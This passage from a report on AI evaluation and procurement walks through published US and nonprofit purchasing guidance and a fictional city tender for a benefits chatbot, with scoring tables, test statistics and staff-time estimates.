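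Repeatable tests would also help with the biggest practical weakness of embedded reviews, that they are hard to compare. METR's main report on Anthropic is about the speed of research, Transluce's on OpenAI will be about the quality of its tests, and Apollo's will be about subversion. Even if all three are excellent, a reader will not be able to tell from them which lab is safer.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) offers a partial solution, because it put several companies through the same procedure. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and, after the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, published a joint report. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at regular intervals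 rather than at product launches, so a company can't prepare for it only when it has a new model to sell. Companies still had to volunteer, and each could withhold the kind of embarrassing fact that a competitor had agreed to release.

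## A worked purchase that uses both methods

A city buying an AI chatbot can borrow most of its procedure from published guidance, which combines lists, dialogue and testing in different proportions.

The US Office of Management and Budget sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. Its director's memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), uses all three. It lists terms that contracts must cover, such as data ownership and privacy, and recommends realistic product demonstrations to "interrogate" what a provider can and can't do. Agencies must test products as far as practicable when they evaluate proposals. After the award, any independent evaluation must use the agency's own data, which the vendor should not be able to see.

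A second memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), supplements the first and dates from December 2025. The Department of Energy (2026) cited both in a letter in May. The second memorandum covers large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and relies mostly on lists. It requires agencies to request four things from vendors: an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides, and a way to report bad answers. Agencies may also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests. An article in Lawfare criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

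The General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other federal agencies, has since moved towards testing. A contract clause effective from 19 October 2026 lets the government run automated assessments of a language model and suspend its use at any time, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially worsens the model's bias, safeguards or performance.

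The Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit that works on public procurement, covers similar material in its two-page *Best practices in AI procurement* (2026). The guide advises buyers to set and weight their criteria before reading any proposals, call other governments that use the product, compare products side by side and require a paid pilot. One of its three questions for every vendor is whether the buyer can see the product in use at a similar agency, not just in a demonstration.

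### Twelve bids, six gates

In this fictional example, a city wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about benefits, such as rent support and childcare subsidies. The city expects 40,000 questions a year and has fixed the price at $240,000 for three years, so vendors compete only on quality. It publishes its gates, its weights and a description of the evidence needed for each mark.

Twelve vendors bid. Seven fail one gate each, and five go through.

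| Gate | Bids that fail |
|---|---|
| The city may test the product and share the results | 1 |
| The city owns its data, and the vendor may not train on them | 2 |
| The product works in English and Spanish | 1 |
| The vendor gives notice before it changes the underlying model | 1 |
| An outside firm has tested the product's security in the past year | 2 |
| The city can leave with 90 days' notice | 0 |

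*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) shows why the first gate may be needed. It describes a prominent law school that nearly signed a licence forbidding any "test or review" of an AI product. The school got the restriction removed at the last minute, which suggests the vendor may not have cared much about it. In the fictional tender, two bidders' standard terms contain a similar ban. The city gives every bidder with a fixable problem five days to fix it. One drops the ban, and the other refuses and is eliminated.

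### Scoring the written answers

A clerk removes the company names from the five remaining bids. Two assessors then mark the answers from 0 to 10 on four dimensions without seeing each other's marks. The table shows both assessors' marks before any discussion, and a total out of 100 based on their averages.

| Bid | Accuracy (40%) | Handling of mistakes (30%) | Data protection (15%) | Support (15%) | Total |
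|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 9, 9 | 8, 9 | 8, 8 | 7, 9 | 85.5 |
| Cedar | 7, 8 | 6, 6 | 6, 8 | 9, 9 | 72.0 |
| Birch | 7, 7 | 8, 7 | 8, 8 | 6, 6 | 71.5 |
| Dogwood | 6, 6 | 5, 6 | 8, 8 | 6, 8 | 63.0 |
| Elm | 4, 7 | 5, 5 | 6, 6 | 7, 7 | 56.5 |

The largest disagreement is over Elm's accuracy. One assessor missed a test log in an appendix and raises the mark from 4 to 7 after reading it. That brings Elm to 62.5, still in fifth place. Alder, Cedar and Birch go on to the interviews.

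### The interviews

A panel of three interviews each finalist twice, for 90 minutes each time. The first interview is with the people who built and tested the product, and the second is with those who would run the service. Each interview begins with the same five questions for every finalist, which take about half an hour. The panel spends the other hour on follow-up questions, moving from the finalist's claims to the evidence for them.

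Alder wrote that its chatbot had answered 96% of 1,200 benefits questions correctly. The panel opens with "Take us through your last accuracy test." Alder's engineer explains that an AI model wrote the questions and another copy of the same model marked the answers. Staff then checked 30 of the answers marked correct and found that six were wrong.

If those 30 are typical, only 80% of the answers marked correct really were, and the chatbot's accuracy is 96% × 80%, or about 77%. Thirty is a small sample, so the true figure could be from about 59% to 89%, but even the top of that range is below 96%.

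The second interview goes no better. According to Alder's bid, the chatbot passes a resident to a caseworker whenever it is unsure. The panel asks to see the last conversation it passed on, and the service manager says the feature won't be ready until the spring.

The panel members separately re-mark all three finalists against the published descriptions. Alder's mark for accuracy falls from 9 to 4 and its mark for handling mistakes from 8.5 to 3, which cuts its total from 85.5 to 49. Cedar's total falls from 72 to 70. Birch's written answers were rather dull, but it produces a dated log of questions that caseworkers wrote and a list of every error, and its total rises from 71.5 to 77.

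### Recording the change

Alder went from first place to last in three hours of conversation, so it may well challenge the result. The tender documents said that the written marks were provisional and that interview evidence could raise or lower them. Without that sentence, the panel would have had trouble defending any change. Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* recommends detailed records of criteria, scoring and decisions. The panel's entry for Alder's accuracy mark looks like this:

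| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim in the bid | 96% of 1,200 questions correct, page 14 |
| Question | Opening question 1, the same for all finalists |
| Answer | An AI model marked the test; staff found 6 errors in the 30 answers they checked |
| Evidence | Spreadsheet that Alder showed on screen, with its title and date |
| Published description | A 9 requires reliable marking by people; a 4 covers a test with unreliable marking |
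| New marks | 4, 4 and 4, which members wrote down before discussion |
| Vendor's reply | Alder confirmed the summary by email the next day |

Alder could still argue that its follow-up questions were harder than its rivals'. The panel can respond by showing the same kind of record for Cedar and Birch, including how their tests were marked.

Dogwood has a better complaint. Its written score was 63, but it lost its place in the final to Alder, whose score was corrected to 49 after its answers proved unreliable. The city's documents had no rule for replacing a finalist, and inventing one now would be risky. In its next tender, the city could name a reserve bid to replace any finalist whose corrected score falls below the reserve's.

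### Two hundred of the city's own cases

The city draws 200 questions at random from last year's benefits helpline and removes personal details. Two caseworkers agree on the right answers before any vendor sees the questions.

They must also agree on what counts as a good result. The Open Contracting Partnership warns that people confuse accuracy with related measures. Suppose the chatbot tells residents whether they may qualify for rent support. Precision is the share of residents it encourages who qualify, and recall is the share of qualifying residents it encourages. A chatbot that encourages everyone has perfect recall and poor precision. The city would rather have some ineligible people apply than have eligible families give up, so it treats a wrong "you don't qualify" as a serious error, along with any answer that could make someone miss a deadline or lose a payment.

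| Result | Birch | Cedar | Alder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 158 | 172 | 148 |
| Declined to answer | 30 | 12 | 8 |
| Minor error | 12 | 13 | 33 |
| Serious error | 0 | 3 | 11 |

New York City's chatbot shows why this stage matters. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that building its foundations cost nearly $600,000. Journalists tested the chatbot in 2024, after its public release, and found that it told businesses to break the law. The New York City Comptroller (2026) later concluded that it appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information.

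### What no errors in 200 means

Birch made no serious errors in 200 questions, but its error rate may still be above zero. A chatbot with a 1.5% chance of a serious error on each question would have a 0.985²⁰⁰ chance, or just under 5%, of making none in 200. So the test rules out rates much above 1.5% with about 95% confidence, but a rate of 1% or even 1.5% is still possible.

Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three. If n random cases contain no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. Here that is 3/200, or 1.5%. With 40,000 questions a year, Birch's chatbot could still give 600 seriously wrong answers.

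To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the city would need 3,000 cases without a serious error. Two markers spending three minutes each on every answer would need 300 hours in total. Continuing to test after launch would take less marking. Four more rounds of 200 cases without a serious error would bring the total to 1,000 and the limit to 0.3%, provided the product stays the same. If Birch switches to a new model, the count starts again, which is why the gate on model changes matters.

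The gap between Birch and Cedar is also less certain than it looks. If both products were equally prone to serious errors, the same product would make all three errors a quarter of the time. If the city had reserved the right to test the top two on another 200 cases, and Cedar had made three more serious errors and Birch none, the chance of equally error-prone products producing such a one-sided result would drop to about 3%.

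### Does the winner depend on the weights?

Under the published rules, the percentage of correct answers in the test replaces the accuracy mark, so Birch's 79% becomes a mark of 7.9. Each serious error takes one point off the mark for handling mistakes, to a minimum of zero. The last row of the table keeps the published weights but removes that deduction.

| Weights: accuracy, mistakes, data, support | Birch | Cedar | Alder |
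|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 15, 15 (published) | **76.6** | 67.4 | 53.6 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | **74.8** | 69.0 | 58.5 |
| 55, 15, 15, 15 | **76.5** | 75.8 | 64.7 |
| 60, 10, 15, 15 | 76.4 | **78.6** | 68.4 |
| 20, 20, 20, 40 | 71.8 | **73.2** | 62.8 |
| Published weights, no deduction | **76.6** | 76.4 | 62.6 |

Birch wins under the published weights and some quite different ones. Cedar wins if the city gives support much more weight, or if it shifts weight from handling mistakes to accuracy until handling mistakes counts for less than about 14%. Alder never wins, although it would have won easily on the written answers alone.

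The deduction affects the result more than any modest change in the weights would. Without it, Birch would lead by only 0.2 points, and it depends on three errors that could partly be bad luck. The city should still apply its published rule, and the panel has no verified fact outside the scores that would justify an override. But the city should tell Cedar plainly that the deduction accounted for most of the gap.

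The contract with Birch starts with a three-month paid pilot. The city should compare residents who use the chatbot with a randomly chosen group who don't, because a tool's popularity is a poor guide to whether it works. Ho and colleagues describe a randomised trial of an AI tool that helped staff in Colorado gather facts for benefits claims. Staff liked the tool, and results looked good compared with past performance, but it did not save time compared with the control group. The tool may have made different reviewers' work more consistent, which a satisfaction survey would have missed.

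### What it costs in staff time

Published guidance gives buyers little help with planning staff time. The London Office of Technology and Innovation, which supports London councils, offers shared checklists for data protection and equality law. Its *AI Procurement Information Governance Checklists* says only that some tasks take under an hour and others continue for weeks or months. The hours below are therefore estimates, and buyers can substitute their own assumptions.

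| Stage | Assumptions for the city | City | Small town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the tender | Questions, gates and descriptions of marks | 60 | 10 |
| Preparing test cases | 200 cases, 10 minutes each, two caseworkers | 67 | 13 |
| Checking gates | 12 bids, 90 minutes each | 18 | 6 |
| Scoring written answers | 5 bids, 4 hours each, two assessors, plus 4 hours of discussion | 44 | 8 |
| Interviews | 6 interviews with a panel of three, plus 4 hours each for preparation and notes | 51 | 6 |
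| Running and marking the test | 600 answers, 3 minutes each, two markers, plus 9 hours of setup | 69 | 20 |
| Decision and records | Meeting, letters to bidders and file | 20 | 5 |
| **Total hours** | | **329** | **68** |

At $60 an hour, the city spends about $20,000, or 8% of the contract price. The test takes 136 hours including preparation, and the interviews take 51.

In this example, the interviews did not change the winner. If the city had skipped them and applied the same test rules to the written marks, Birch would have beaten Cedar by 75.1 to 67.4, and Alder would still have scored 53.6. The interviews showed why Alder's chatbot did badly and that a feature Alder had sold as finished was missing. They would matter more for a product whose worst failures a set of questions can't reveal, such as one that also changes residents' records.

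Testing all five surviving bids would have added about 46 hours, roughly the time the city spent scoring written answers. The city could have tested first and then read only the best performers' answers on data protection and support, which would also have given Dogwood a fair chance.

### A town with one buyer

A small town can't put three people on a panel, and it may get only four bids. LOTI notes that one person can do most of the tasks in a smaller purchase. For purchases below the tender threshold or from an existing framework agreement, the Open Contracting Partnership suggests checking only for standard security documents, a service agreement and clear prices.

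The town's estimate of 68 hours is based on adapting another city's tender documents and using one assessor. The town interviews each of two finalists once. It keeps all 200 test cases because, if no case failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1.5% with 200 cases but 6% with 50.

A town can manage the test by sharing the preparation with other towns. If five towns each write 40 cases and check another town's 40, each spends about 13 hours. Sharing works for benefits that have the same rules everywhere, but each town has to write its own questions about local schemes. The towns should also replace some of the questions after each purchase, since vendors that took the last test may have kept a copy.

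A buyer working alone mainly loses a second opinion. A buyer from a neighbouring town could mark a sample of the answers and sit in on the interviews, and the first buyer could do the same in return. The neighbour should also check any answer that disqualifies a bidder, because one tired official can easily miss an appendix, as one of the city's assessors did with Elm's.

A permanent shared unit would be better, as long as someone keeps paying for it. Ho and colleagues point to the federal Office of Evaluation Sciences, which completed more than 120 evaluations for different agencies from 2015, with temporary specialists in some key roles. That office no longer exists, so towns that rely on a shared unit should keep their own copies of the test cases and marking rules.

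### Signs that the process has gone wrong

Near-identical scores are one warning sign. The city's two assessors gave the same mark 12 times out of 20. If each mark had an independent 60% chance of matching, all 20 would match in about one in 27,000 purchases, so a perfect match would suggest that one assessor had copied the other or that they had talked first. If every bidder gets a 7 or an 8, the assessors may be honest, but the question isn't helping them choose.

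Another warning sign is a run of overrides that all favour the incumbent. Suppose a city has overridden its formula five times, and the incumbent gained every time. If each override were equally likely to help or hurt the incumbent, this would happen about 3% of the time. There may be a good explanation, such as switching costs that the formula leaves out, but those costs then belong in the next tender's criteria, where rivals can see them.

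Unchecked answers are the hardest problem to notice, because the file looks complete. To find them, the chair can pick ten marks at random and ask what each assessor looked at. If the reply is usually "the vendor's own statement", the two assessors have mostly copied claims from the bids without checking them.

A file can also be full of accurate figures that don't measure what matters. Ho and colleagues examined the US Department of Homeland Security's business case for maintaining a system that flags potentially dangerous travellers and cargo. The department reported beating its target on every measure, including uptime, inspections carried out and the value of drugs seized, but none of the measures covered how often the system was wrong.
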